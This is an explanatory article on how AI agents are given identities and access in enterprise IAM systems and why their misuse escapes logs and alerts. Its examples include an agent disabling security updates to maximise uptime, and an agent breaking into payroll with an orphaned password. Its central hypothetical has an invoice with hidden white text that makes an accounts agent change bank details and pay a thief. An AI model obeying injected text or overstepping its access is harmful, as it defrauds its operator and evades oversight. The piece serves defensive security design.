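# AI agents as authorised identities in access management, and why their misuse can escape security alerts

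## How organisations grant access and watch for misuse

Identity and access management (IAM) systems grant or refuse people and programs access to an organisation's resources, and record those decisions. Employees use these systems when they log in, and programs use them when they exchange keys. Security monitoring systems collect the records and search them for signs of an attack. Organisations built both kinds of system for people and ordinary programs, but are now adding AI agents. An agent is software in which a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out. It can send emails, change database records or pay bills, but like an employee, it needs access to the systems involved.

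A hypothetical company runs an agent in its accounts department. The agent is allowed to read suppliers' invoices, edit supplier records (including bank details) and make payments of up to $10,000. On most days it reads invoices, looks up the suppliers and pays them, as a junior clerk would.

### One request, from login to log entry

Suppose an ordinary invoice arrives and the agent sends the payment system a request to pay it. The request must first state which principal it comes from, a step called identification. In IAM, a principal is any person, program or AI agent that the access system can recognise and give permissions to. Because anyone can state a name, the sender must then prove the claim, which is called authentication. A person typically does this with a password and a code from a phone, and a program with a secret key or a certificate. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South,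 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, treats authentication as the "who" that a service must have before it can decide whether this agent may do this thing, for this party, now.

Once the agent has authenticated, an authorisation server issues it a token, a digital pass that the agent presents with its requests. Each token has a scope, the list of actions it permits. The accounts agent's scope covers reading invoices, editing supplier records and making payments up to the limit. The usual standard for such tokens is OAuth. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes OAuth as a set of specifications for generating, protecting and delivering tokens.

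The payment system then checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, and that its scope covers a payment of this size. If the token passes these checks, the system allows the payment.

Designs differ in where the decision to grant access is made. South recommends that individual services leave it to a central authorisation server, so that administrators can set policy in one place. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a stricter design with two components. One evaluates the agent's identity, the target service, the requested scope and the agent's usual behaviour, but holds no credentials. The other issues short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens, and only after receiving a signed approval from the first. An intruder who takes over one component therefore cannot both approve a request and issue the token for it.

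Some systems check an agent's permissions only once, when it starts up, and reuse the result afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, warns that an attacker can exploit an approval long after it should have lapsed.

The last step is the log entry, which typically records the principal, what it requested, when, and the result, though the exact fields vary by product. None of the steps so far checks whether the company owes the money.

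### One log entry, from storage to analyst

Companies produce far more log entries than their staff could read, so most send them to a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from many sources, puts them into a common format and applies detection rules. The system receives the entry for the invoice payment along with records of logins, file downloads and network connections from the rest of the company.

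A detection rule is a pattern that somebody wrote in advance, such as twenty failed logins followed by a successful one. Many organisations also use a behaviour baseline, a learned model of an account's normal activity, and flag departures from it. Vendors sell this method as user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA). If the accounts agent has paid a handful of suppliers every weekday for six months, forty payments on a Sunday night would stand out against its baseline even without a rule about Sunday payments.

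When an entry matches a rule or departs far enough from the baseline, the SIEM sends an alert to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews alerts and investigates possible attacks. An analyst looks at the surrounding entries and may phone the account's owner, then closes the alert as a false positive (an alert on harmless activity) or opens an investigation. If the attack is real, the team can disable the account and revoke its tokens.

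An entry that triggers neither test stays in storage. An analyst may find it months later while investigating something else, but nothing prompts anyone to open it on the day it is recorded. The accounts agent's routine payments all stay in storage, as they should.

### What an agent adds to a fixed program

Companies have let programs pay bills for decades. A conventional payment program takes the amount from one field and the account number from another, as its code specifies, and a sentence in the invoice's footer has no effect on it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers on agent security, contrasts these largely pre-programmed workflows with agents, which can decide what to do while running, based on the task and whatever text they are reading.

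The model receives a task, drafts a plan, and calls tools to fetch information or change something. The result of each call becomes part of the text from which it works out the next step. For the accounts agent, that text includes the company's instructions and the full contents of the invoice, which somebody outside the company wrote. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, trace the difficulty to this mixture. Conventional software keeps its control logic apart from untrusted data, whereas an agent assembles its control logic at run time from language that mixes instructions with untrusted data. South sees a related problem with consent. A click on a button is a clear, auditable sign of what a user wants, but when the user forwards an email thread or gives a spoken instruction with a scanned invoice, the agent has to work out how much authority the user meant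 to give it.

Prompt injection exploits the mixture of instructions and data in what an agent reads. An attacker hides instructions in that material, and the agent follows them. Kim and colleagues distinguish this from an attack that contains no instructions, in which the attacker only plants a false value, for instance in a financial field, and the agent uses it as if it were correct. A conventional payment program is also vulnerable to planted values, but prompt injection works only on software that takes instructions from prose.

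An agent can also go wrong without an attacker, by meeting its stated goal in a way that undermines the goal's purpose. The Australian guidance gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that turns off security updates because they cause reboots.

All this makes it hard to decide what permissions an agent should have. The standard principle is least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its job requires. For a fixed program, an administrator can read the code and list the access it needs. Booth and colleagues asked industry how to apply the principle to an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

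### Four ways to give an agent access

The quickest way to grant an agent access is to let it use a person's own credentials. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the concept paper's authors, says people commonly give agents their personal and work logins, based on public comments and conversations with the industry rather than a count. In a frequent variant, the agent runs on an employee's laptop under the employee's local account. Specialists call this impersonation. The agent has all the person's access, and Arcjet's *AI Agent Identity and On-Behalf-Of Authorization*, a vendor's explainer, notes that the receiving system might not detect that a separate actor exists.

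A second method is a shared service account, which is an account used by a program, traditionally one with fixed behaviour. According to Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026), many teams have given their agents one of these, or a shared API key (a fixed secret string that gives access to a service), and left it in a configuration file. Okta sells identity software and has an interest in the diagnosis, but NIST describes the same practice and objects to it for the same reasons. An API key does not prove who is using it, and it usually gives access to far more of the service than one task requires. If several agents share an account, the log shows which account was used but not which agent acted or for whom.

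With delegation, an agent acts on behalf of a person and uses some or all of that person's permissions, while the receiving system can still tell the two apart. OAuth supports this through token exchange, in which a program presents one token and requests another suited to the task. In a demonstration Okta built in its own lab, a security analyst logged in and directed an agent to inspect a production server. The agent exchanged tokens to obtain one that named both the analyst and itself. A policy check confirmed that this agent was allowed to reach this kind of server, and the system issued a certificate valid only for that session. The sequence took 37 seconds. The token required the analyst's login, so the record ties the agent's session to a particular person.

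*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes agents that act for a user, whose identity and intent are passed along with the work, from agents that run from start to finish with no active user. An agent of the second kind, such as an accounts agent that clears the invoice queue overnight, needs an agent identity, which is an account or credential issued to the agent itself and separate from any person's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors advise developers to build every agent as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates.

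An agent may need both delegated authority and its own identity. South describes agents that alternate between working independently and working on a user's behalf, and NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials bound to the person or system that operates it. Official practice is still forming. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published the concept paper in February 2026, and its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page lists the project as still soliciting comments.

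### Permission and task authority

In this version of the example, the company has followed the best of this advice, and its accounts agent has its own identity, its own keys and a short-lived token. An attacker sends an invoice that appears to come from a regular supplier. It contains a line of white text on a white background, which no person would notice but which the agent reads with the rest. The line is an instruction to replace the supplier's bank details with a new account number and pay the invoice at once. The agent changes the details and pays $9,400.

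Access management worked correctly throughout, even though the money went to a thief. The agent's identity was genuine, and it was authorised to read invoices, edit supplier records and pay up to $10,000. It read an invoice, edited a supplier record and paid $9,400, and the logs recorded these actions accurately.

The access system checked permission, which is what it allows the agent to do. The problem was with task authority, which is what the person who set the task meant the agent to do. The accounts manager meant it to pay suppliers what the company owed them, not to accept new bank details from any stranger who sent a PDF. Zhou and Zhang make a closely related distinction, that information an agent comes across may properly influence its decisions without granting it any authority. The bank details on an invoice are evidence of where a supplier wants its money sent, but they are not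 approval to send it there. The payment system cannot apply that distinction because it receives only a valid request from the agent, with no trace of the sentence that prompted it.

Pankit Desai, co-founder of the security company Sequretek, told the trade magazine PCQuest that employees often recognise when something their permissions allow lies outside their job, but a company cannot assume that an agent will. He added that an agent often receives its permissions when it is created, and because it is difficult to define access precisely for a single task, those permissions are broader than the task requires. The limits of what an agent is authorised to do for a task mostly go unwritten. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, which suggests that standards are far from being able to check it. Companies can express some of that intent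 through tighter permissions, but rarely all of it.

The Australian guidance contains a similar scenario, also hypothetical. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to modify contracts and approve payments "without triggering alerts", while the audit logs look legitimate. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program with wide powers acts for somebody who lacks them. MITRE's *CWE-441*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, explains that this hides the attacker because the target receives the request from the trusted system and never from the attacker directly. The agencies blame excessive privilege for much of the damage in their scenario. The accounts agent is a harder case because each of its three permissions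 has an everyday use.

### Misuse, theft and intrusion

Misuse, in the strict sense, is the use of a valid permission outside task authority, whether because of an attacker, a manipulated input or the agent's own choice. This is the main subject here. People who discuss agent security often conflate it with two other things.

One form of misuse is token theft, in which an attacker copies the accounts agent's token from a configuration file and makes payments from a laptop elsewhere, without the agent doing anything. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, and NIST points out that they contain no proof that the holder is the rightful one. Technical remedies include a protocol that ties a token to a key its owner holds. Revoking the stolen token ends the attack. If the agent has instead been manipulated by a doctored invoice, revoking its token stops it only until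 the company issues a new one, and the next doctored invoice may work just as well if nothing else has changed.

Intrusion occurs when an agent enters a system it has no permission to use. Suppose an accounts agent needs information and tries the payroll system. Normally the access system refuses and logs the refusal, which a detection rule can pick up. However, NIST warns that an agent pursuing a goal may exploit a software flaw or find orphaned credentials, which are logins that still work although nobody looks after them. If the agent enters payroll with a former employee's forgotten password, the payroll log will show a successful login by that employee.

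## What identity logs record when an agent acts

Someone investigating the accounts agent's $9,400 payment to a thief would focus most on the earlier change to the supplier's bank details, because it would also send every later payment to that supplier to the thief's account. The finance system logs the change as a single entry, and its contents depend on how the company gave the agent access.

The records below show the same change under each of the four arrangements. They omit most of the fields a real product would include. Dana Reed is the accounts manager who gave the agent its task, and `svc-finance` is a service account the agent shares with two older programs.

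```
Borrowed login
09:14  user=dana.reed  action=edit_bank_details  supplier=4471  result=allowed

Shared service account
09:14  user=svc-finance  action=edit_bank_details  supplier=4471  result=allowed

Delegation
09:14  user=dana.reed  actor=accounts-agent  action=edit_bank_details  supplier=4471  result=allowed

Agent identity
09:14  user=accounts-agent  action=edit_bank_details  supplier=4471  result=allowed
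```

An investigator would want to know which agent made the change, for whom, on what task, and what prompted it.

| Arrangement | Which agent? | For whom? | On what task? | Prompted by what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | No. The entry looks like Dana's own work | Dana, if an agent acted at all | No | No |
| Shared service account | No. Any of three programs could have made the change | No | No | No |
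| Delegation | Yes | Dana | No | No |
| Agent identity | Yes | Not in the entry. A separate register may list the agent's owner | No | No |

The last two columns would distinguish misuse from ordinary work, but they are empty in all four records. If the supplier really had changed banks, and Dana had confirmed it by phone and told the agent to update the record, the log entry would be the same. The finance system can log only what reaches it, which includes neither Dana's instruction nor the hidden sentence in the invoice. To fill those columns, the company would also need records from the software that runs the agent, which a later section discusses.

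Even when an agent has its own identity, that identity does not show whom the agent was acting for. A register of agents can list Dana as the person responsible for `accounts-agent`, but if her whole department forwards invoices to it, the register will not show whose invoice led to this change.

### Borrowed logins and shared accounts

Many systems log an agent's call exactly as they would log one the user made directly. South calls the result a "black hole for accountability and forensics", though the paper gives no figures for how often this happens. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which published South's paper, made a stronger claim in comments it filed with NIST that March. It argues that when an agent logs in as a person, the agent's actions look like that person's in every audit log, SIEM and compliance report, and a forensic investigation cannot establish which of the two was responsible.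 Members of the group behind the filing described private equity firms whose AI assistants log in to SharePoint and email systems this way. These practitioners have a stake in better standards, and their accounts show that the practice exists in sensitive places but not how common it is.

"Cannot establish" may be a little too strong, because a log often contains more than a name. It might also include a network address, a device or the name of the software that made the request, and Dana is unlikely to have typed forty edits in one minute. But these are only clues, and they are weakest in the common case where the agent runs on Dana's laptop under her account and so shares her address and device. NIST objects to such local deployments because they undermine non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that the person cannot credibly deny it. Dana could truthfully say that she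 never changed the bank details, but an employee who had changed them to commit fraud could say the same and blame the agent. A controlled experiment, described in a later section, produced a log entry with the wrong party's name.

A shared service account protects Dana from suspicion but gives an investigator less to start from. If the other two programs that use `svc-finance` are conventional, the investigator can read their code and rule them out, since a program that only exports reports cannot edit a supplier record. Two agents that share the account are harder to tell apart this way, because both may be able to edit supplier records and neither has code that determines when it will do so.

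### The actor claim in a delegated token

Delegation produces the fullest of the four records because the agent's token names two parties. The mechanism comes from RFC 8693, the OAuth token exchange standard, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020. The tokens are usually JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), signed lists of named fields called claims. The accounts agent's token might contain the following:

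```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.company.example",
  "aud":   "https://finance.company.example",
  "sub":   "dana.reed",
  "act":   { "sub": "accounts-agent" },
  "scope": "suppliers:edit",
  "exp":   1793265600
}
```

The first claim, `iss`, is the issuer, the authorisation server that created and signed the token. The audience, `aud`, is the service that should accept it, so a payroll system that received this token ought to refuse it. The subject, `sub`, is the party whose authority the request relies on, here Dana.

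The actor claim, `act`, identifies the party using that authority. Its `sub` names the agent. It can also have its own `iss`, because two organisations might each run something called `accounts-agent`, and the two claims together tell them apart. The actor claim only identifies the agent. The token's limits are outside it, in `scope` and `exp`. The `exp` claim gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970 (here, 09:20 UTC on 29 October 2026).

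Without the `act` line, the finance system would still accept the token as Dana's, and the agent would be impersonating her. The token exchange standard, RFC 8693, permits tokens with or without this line, so using the standard does not guarantee that a company's logs will identify its agents.

The standard also has a claim called `may_act`, which can appear in Dana's own token and names a party that may act for her. The authorisation server can use it to check that the agent is entitled to a delegated token, but the claim describes a standing arrangement between Dana and the agent and contains nothing about this invoice.

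Actor claims can also form a chain. If the accounts agent hands the supplier update to a second agent, the new token's `act` claim names the second agent and contains another `act` that names the first. The finance system can log the whole chain, but the standard requires it to base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, concludes that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well but that nobody has deployed a standard for verifying a chain of several. Each step in such a chain should narrow the permissions. NIST points to a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, that aims to carry the original authorisation along the chain, with less authority at each step.

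The actor claim is in the token but reaches the log only if some component copies it there. South assigns this job to the policy enforcement point, the component (often a gateway) that intercepts each request before it reaches the service. It can read both names from the token and log them. If a logging system records only `sub`, the entry will show only Dana, just as it would with a borrowed login.

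Older services create a similar problem. South describes a gateway that exchanges the agent's detailed token for the simple API key that an older application, such as a company's finance software, expects. This lets the company use modern agent identities without replacing that software. But the software receives only the key, so its log is likely to show one shared credential, and an analyst would have to match its entries with the gateway's to identify the agent.

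The names can also be missing from the log when an agent reaches an application through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools and data. The agent authenticates to an MCP server, which then makes its own authenticated request to the application. When South wrote in October 2025, MCP had not fully standardised that second step, and developers often built their own solutions. Depending on the solution, the application's log might name Dana, the agent or the server's own account.

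### What an agent's name identifies

The table's "yes" under "which agent?" needs some qualification, because `accounts-agent` could refer to several things. Otsuka and colleagues separate four kinds of identity that people tend to treat as one. The model is the trained system, which many companies may use at once. The agent is a particular configuration of the model, with its own instructions, tools and credentials. The workload is one running copy of the agent on one machine, and thousands of copies may run at the same time. Delegated identity is the authority that any of these holds on somebody's behalf.

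Suppose a colleague of Dana's had removed the line in the accounts agent's instructions that told it to query new bank details, the day before the theft. The agent would have become easier to fool, but its account name, keys and log entries would look the same. A workload credential would not reveal the edit either, because it authenticates the container and not the content, according to Otsuka and colleagues. It proves that a trusted process sent the request but does not guarantee what that process will do next.

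One remedy is to add detail to the identity. South describes a near-term design, the enhanced service account, in which the token also includes the agent's model, provider and version. An investigator could then see, for example, that the supplier's record changed an hour after a model upgrade. Booth and colleagues asked industry which of these details an agent's identity must include, and whether they should stay fixed or change with each task.

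A log can also contain a valid identifier that an investigator cannot trace to anyone responsible for the agent. To handle growth, MCP originally let any program register itself with a server and receive credentials. South criticises this because the registration need not connect the program to any developer or organisation.

### Microsoft Entra as a detailed case

Companies use Microsoft Entra ID to log people and programs in to Microsoft's cloud and many other applications. Its sign-in logs record logins and the issuing of tokens, and its audit logs record changes to the company's directory, such as a new user account. Microsoft's general guide to these records lists four types of sign-in log. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the accounts agent.

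| Sign-in log | What Microsoft puts in it | When the accounts agent would probably appear there |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive user | A person supplies a password, code or fingerprint | It types Dana's password into a login page |
| Non-interactive user | An application obtains a token on a person's behalf, with no new login | It uses permissions that Dana delegated, or reuses her session |
| Service principal | A program signs in with its own secret or certificate | It uses a shared service account or its own agent identity |
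| Managed identity | A resource in Microsoft's cloud signs in with secrets that the cloud manages | It runs on such a resource and borrows the resource's identity |

Microsoft confirms in a newer documentation page on agents that their sign-ins may appear in any of the four log types. The type depends on whether the agent signs in with permissions that a user delegated or with its own. An analyst who searches only the service principal log, where one would expect to find software, could therefore miss an agent that works on Dana's behalf.

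The logs also group repeated sign-ins. An application may fetch a new token every hour for the same user, and Entra combines these sign-ins into one row with a count when the application, user, IP address, status and resource all match. An analyst can expand the row to see each timestamp, but a quick look gives a poor impression of how active the agent was.

The network address in a log entry may not show where an agent is running. When a server-side program that can keep a secret renews a token for a user, the non-interactive log records the address used to obtain the original token, which may differ from the address that sent the renewal. If Dana signed in at her desk and an agent on a distant server then renewed her token all night, the entries could all show her desk's address. This makes the address less useful to an investigator trying to distinguish Dana's activity from the agent's.

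#### Old categories and new markers

Microsoft Entra's audit log records agents under categories that Microsoft created for other things. Creating a blueprint, the template from which a company creates agents, appears as "Add application". Creating an agent identity appears as "Add service principal", and creating a user account for an agent appears as "Add user". A company that already has a detection rule for new service principals will therefore get an alert when somebody creates an agent identity. But the alert will look like any other unless the analyst or the rule checks a further field.

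That field, `agentType`, is set to `notAgentic` for an ordinary user, application or service principal. Any other value means an agent was involved. Separate values mark a blueprint, the blueprint's own service principal, an agent identity and an agent's user account. The field can appear beside the party that initiated a change, the party that performed it and the object it affected, so an analyst can distinguish an agent that altered an account from an administrator who altered an agent. A second field, `blueprintId`, connects an agent identity to its template. If one agent proves easy to manipulate, the company can use this field to find others built from the same template.

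The marker depends on the agent having an agent identity in Entra. Entra records an agent that logs in with Dana's password as Dana, and one that uses an ordinary service account as an ordinary service principal. In both cases the field would presumably read `notAgentic`, which an analyst might take as evidence that no agent was involved.

The marker can also be lost when logs are collected. Companies often retrieve these logs through Microsoft Graph, a programming interface to Microsoft's services. Graph returns two of the `agentType` values, including the one for an agent's user account, only if the request includes an optional header asking for newer values. A SIEM connector written before those values existed may not send the header.

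#### When the fields appeared

A log entry from 2025 without an agent marker may still record a change made by an agent, because the marker may not have existed yet. Microsoft introduced the separate log for non-interactive sign-ins in November 2020, but the agent markers appear to be newer. Microsoft announced a filter labelled "is Agent" and a matching Graph resource, `agentSignIn`, in an undated post that describes the May 2025 launch of Entra Agent ID, the company's product for agent identities, as recent. Microsoft's general guide to the sign-in logs still did not mention agents in September 2025. By May 2026, the page about agents described `agentType` and `blueprintId` as changes to the structure of the audit log, but it gave no date for either.

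#### From the sign-in to the action

Even a correctly marked sign-in record shows only that the accounts agent obtained a token at 9:10. The change of bank details at 9:14 happened in the finance system, so only that system's log or the gateway's would record it, and someone has to link that entry to the sign-in.

An analyst can trace a suspicious call to one of Microsoft's own services back to the sign-in that made it possible. Each sign-in entry has a unique token identifier, and the Graph activity log, which records calls to services such as email and files, includes a matching identifier for each call. When Microsoft announced the agent filter, it also added a session identifier, as part of a wider effort to put linkable identifiers across its logs. The same method would work for another company's finance application only if that application kept a comparable identifier in its own log.

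The service principal log also leaves out sign-ins by Microsoft's own applications for internal jobs with no user involved, so that customers do not pay to store them. Some calls in the Graph activity log therefore have no matching sign-in. Microsoft later previewed a separate, optional log stream that records token requests when its own applications authenticate to one another.

Audit logs in the other two large clouds have long had fields for recording actions taken with borrowed permissions. AWS CloudTrail, which records activity in Amazon's cloud, describes the requester in an element called `userIdentity`. When a program takes on a role, a temporary set of permissions, this element identifies the role and can include a `sourceIdentity`, a label for the original party that stays the same if the program switches roles. Google Cloud's audit logs record the requester as `principalEmail`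 and, when one identity acts through a service account, can list the identities behind it in `serviceAccountDelegationInfo`. These fields serve a similar purpose to the actor claim, but their designers built them for people and conventional programs, so they can show that someone acted through an account without showing whether the actor was an AI agent.

Product documentation shows that a company could have these records, but not how many companies collect them or whether anyone reads them. The audit and sign-in logs come with every edition of Entra, but the Graph activity log requires one of the two premium licences, and the customer has to send its entries to a storage destination. A company could decide at either step that it can do without this log, and may only discover the mistake during an investigation.

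### NIST's proposals on logging

The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues addresses more of the questions in the table than current products do. It proposes work on linking each agent's actions to the agent's own identity, and on showing what the agent did, what data it generated and what resulted. It also proposes linking specific users to agents, which would answer "for whom". An item on data flows would record where user prompts and other inputs came from, so that an access system could take their origin into account. In the accounts example, the request to change the bank details might arrive with a note that it came from an emailed PDF. This item comes closest to answering what prompted an action, but the paper lists it as a topic to explore and gives no design.

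The paper then lists two questions for industry about auditing. The first is how to ensure that agents log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner". Logging actions this way is a familiar problem with partial solutions. Microsoft, for example, states that nobody can change or delete the entries in its sign-in logs. Intent is much harder to record. The obvious source is the agent's own explanation, but after reading the doctored invoice, the accounts agent might sincerely log that it was "updating bank details as requested by the supplier". Tamper-proof storage would preserve this explanation, which would probably reassure an analyst.

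The second question is how to link an agent's action to a human authorisation that nobody can later deny. South describes one mechanism, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, in which the agent pauses before a sensitive step and the user approves or refuses it on a separate device. The request can include a message explaining the proposed action, and the system keeps an audit trail of each decision. The log could then show that Dana approved the change to supplier 4471 at 9:13.

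Such a record would prove that she pressed the button, but its value beyond that depends on what she saw and how carefully she looked. The agent can supply the explanation in the message, so a manipulated agent may describe the change as routine. NIST also warns that people who receive too many requests start to approve them by reflex, which undermines the accountability that approvals are supposed to provide. Otsuka and colleagues add that this form of consent is too slow for autonomous agents. It suits rare and serious actions, and a change of bank details may well be one.

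The concept paper drew around 650 emailed responses from industry, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, a trade press report from an authentication conference. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme and co-wrote the paper, told the conference that respondents disagreed about whether to extend existing standards or replace them, with more favouring extension. NIST also decided to include consumer uses of agents, which the concept paper had set aside to focus on uses within companies.

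The next publication was *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a 27 October post by Booth (2026) and three co-authors. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the ten tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. They also call for a tamper-evident trail of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter. Tamper-evident means that an alteration will show, which is a more modest goal than the "tamper-proof" of the February question. Biometric Update's summary mentions a record of actions but does not mention intent. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

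The NCCoE has not yet published practical guidance. In April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues judged the concept paper's direction sound but found no instructions that anyone could implement. The programme entry for a talk that Galluzzo was due to give on 10 November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), still described the demonstration project as planned. A week later the NCCoE was still taking comments, now with no fixed deadline. It has published a summary of the comments and opened an online hub for the project's materials. (Its pages now use "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI" because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use the term.) The final product will be a practice guide with example systems built in the centre's laboratory from commercially available technology, including the architectures and build details.

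## Why permitted actions raise no alert

The change to supplier 4471's bank details passed an access check, was logged and reached the SIEM without triggering an alert. The argument that no monitoring system could have caught it has several steps, some much weaker than others.

### What an access check compares

An access check compares a request with a policy. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, an OpenID Foundation standard, define the message that a gateway sends to the component that makes the decision. The message must name a subject (the principal), an action and a resource. It can also include a context, such as the time or the location of the request. For the change of bank details, it might read:

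```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "accounts-agent" },
  "action":   { "name": "edit_bank_details" },
  "resource": { "type": "supplier", "id": "4471" },
  "context":  { "time": "2026-10-29T09:14:00Z" }
}
```

The reply is only required to contain a decision, `true` or `false`. The message doesn't include the agent's reason for the change, so an update that Dana had confirmed by phone and the update the thief wanted would both get `true`.

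The standard has no field for purpose, although developers can add their own attributes. Byun and Li built access control around purpose in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*. They start from the observation that a privacy policy usually restricts what a company may use data for, and often doesn't mention who may see it. In their design, the company arranges its purposes in a tree, with "marketing" above "direct marketing" and "direct marketing" above "email offers". It labels each piece of data with its allowed and prohibited purposes. Every request also has a purpose, and the database grants access only if that purpose falls under an allowed branch and no prohibition covers it.

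Byun and Li concede that determining or verifying the purpose of a request "is not trivial", and propose to derive it from the user's role and circumstances. That would not have helped here, because the accounts agent's role is to process supplier invoices, and it was processing one when it made the change.

Newer designs for agents have a similar weakness. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) attaches a purpose to each grant of authority, and a monitor outside the language model blocks any action whose stated purpose falls outside the grant. The monitor only compares labels, so it can match `contract.summarize/format` to the broader purpose `contract.summarize`, but it does not infer anyone's intent from text.

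In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), the person who starts a session declares the task in advance by listing permitted actions and resources, along with prohibitions that override them. A check against this list would have stopped the thief if Dana had declared a task that covered paying invoices but not editing supplier records. But genuine supplier updates arrive every week, and if she had included them for that reason, the thief's update would have passed too. Muruaga acknowledges that the model does not stop a compromised agent from making a bad choice that fits both its permissions and the declared task.

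An ordinary access check does not test the purpose of a request. A company can add the task as an input, but the check will only be as precise as what someone wrote down beforehand.

### What a detector can tell apart

Detection rules and behaviour baselines run after the access check and can consider many events together, but they have only the recorded information to work from. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, state this limit precisely in a study of how to find unapproved AI agents on company laptops. They divide what an observer can see of a running program *p* into its behaviour, β(*p*), and its identity, ι(*p*):

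```
x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))
```

A program's behaviour, β, includes the processes it starts and the number, timing and volume of its network connections. Its identity, ι, consists of names, including those of the software and the services it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if β(*a*) = β(*b*) but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*). For example, a script might repeatedly query a language model and run the commands it returns. Its twin would be the same script querying an ordinary online service instead, with the same pattern of connections and commands.

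If a detector *f* uses behaviour alone, then *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*) for any behavioural twins *a* and *b*, because *f* receives the same input both times and has to return the same output. If *a* is an agent and *b* is not, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the other program. Canale and Soulis call this proposition trivial, and say its triviality matters because no improvement to the algorithm can change this result. They propose also checking identity, in particular which service the program is talking to. A later section covers their tests of this.

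The same reasoning applies to proper and improper uses of one permission, although Canale and Soulis do not extend it to them. Suppose Dana confirmed one change of bank details by phone, and another was the change the thief wanted. If everything the company recorded about the two changes is the same, any detector that works only from those records must treat them alike. Flagging such changes at random does not help, because a detector that flags 30% of them will catch 30% of the bad ones and raise a false alarm on 30% of the good ones.

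Twin programs have different identities, so a detector can tell them apart by checking names. That check can't identify the misuse in the accounts example because the same agent makes both changes, and better proof of identity wouldn't help.

However, this holds only if the two records are the same, which depends on what the company logs. No one could tell the two changes apart from the four log entries in the previous section, partly because none of them included the new account number. Some logging guidance permits this gap. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) examines the seven minimum audit fields in a specification called AIMS and finds that they cover the requested action but omit the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient. In its list of agent risks, OWASP, a software security organisation, does ask companies to log these arguments.

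In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) also say that the important information is in these arguments. Their company, Aurite AI, is developing a product to control agents, so they have a commercial interest in the problem. They point out that a network rule that lets an agent reach the payments system does not limit which payments the agent can make.

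Logging the account number would make the two records differ, but a detector would still need other data to tell whether the number was suspicious. For example, it could check whether the same number already appears under another supplier.

Timing and data volume can also distinguish events that look alike in a short log entry. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this limit to their argument. They note that an agent and a script can match exactly, but that real ones may differ in ways a more detailed detector could use, such as how soon a command follows the end of a model's response. In the accounts example, a genuine change might follow a phone call and a day's wait, while the thief's came moments after the agent opened a PDF. If an agent that normally sends an auditor one page suddenly sent 400, the change would stand out in any log that recorded file sizes.

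*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) is more pessimistic about logs. It argues that SIEM and UEBA products date from a time when security teams could see an attack only after something had happened, such as a failed login or a file being written. With agents, the plan for an attack often exists first as text. An instruction to summarise a configuration file and post the summary to a web address describes a theft in plain English, and the paper calls the log line that later reaches the SIEM "merely its shadow". The paper uses SIEM as an analogy and did not test one, so it gives a good reason to record the text but does not measure how much a SIEM misses without it.

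### The confused deputy

The classic example of an access check that worked correctly and still allowed harm comes from the 1970s. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. A customer could name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept statistics about its use. The company's billing file was in the same directory.

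One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging information. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy blames the compiler's two sources of authority, which were the customer who ran it and its own permission to write in the directory. The compiler could not specify to the operating system which authority it was using. If it had tried to open the billing file on the customer's authority, the system would have refused. Hardy proposes replacing file names with capabilities, which both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not point the compiler at it.

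The accounts agent is the same kind of deputy, because it uses its own authority to write the thief's account number. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this situation as one in which the agent is authorized but the use is not intended.

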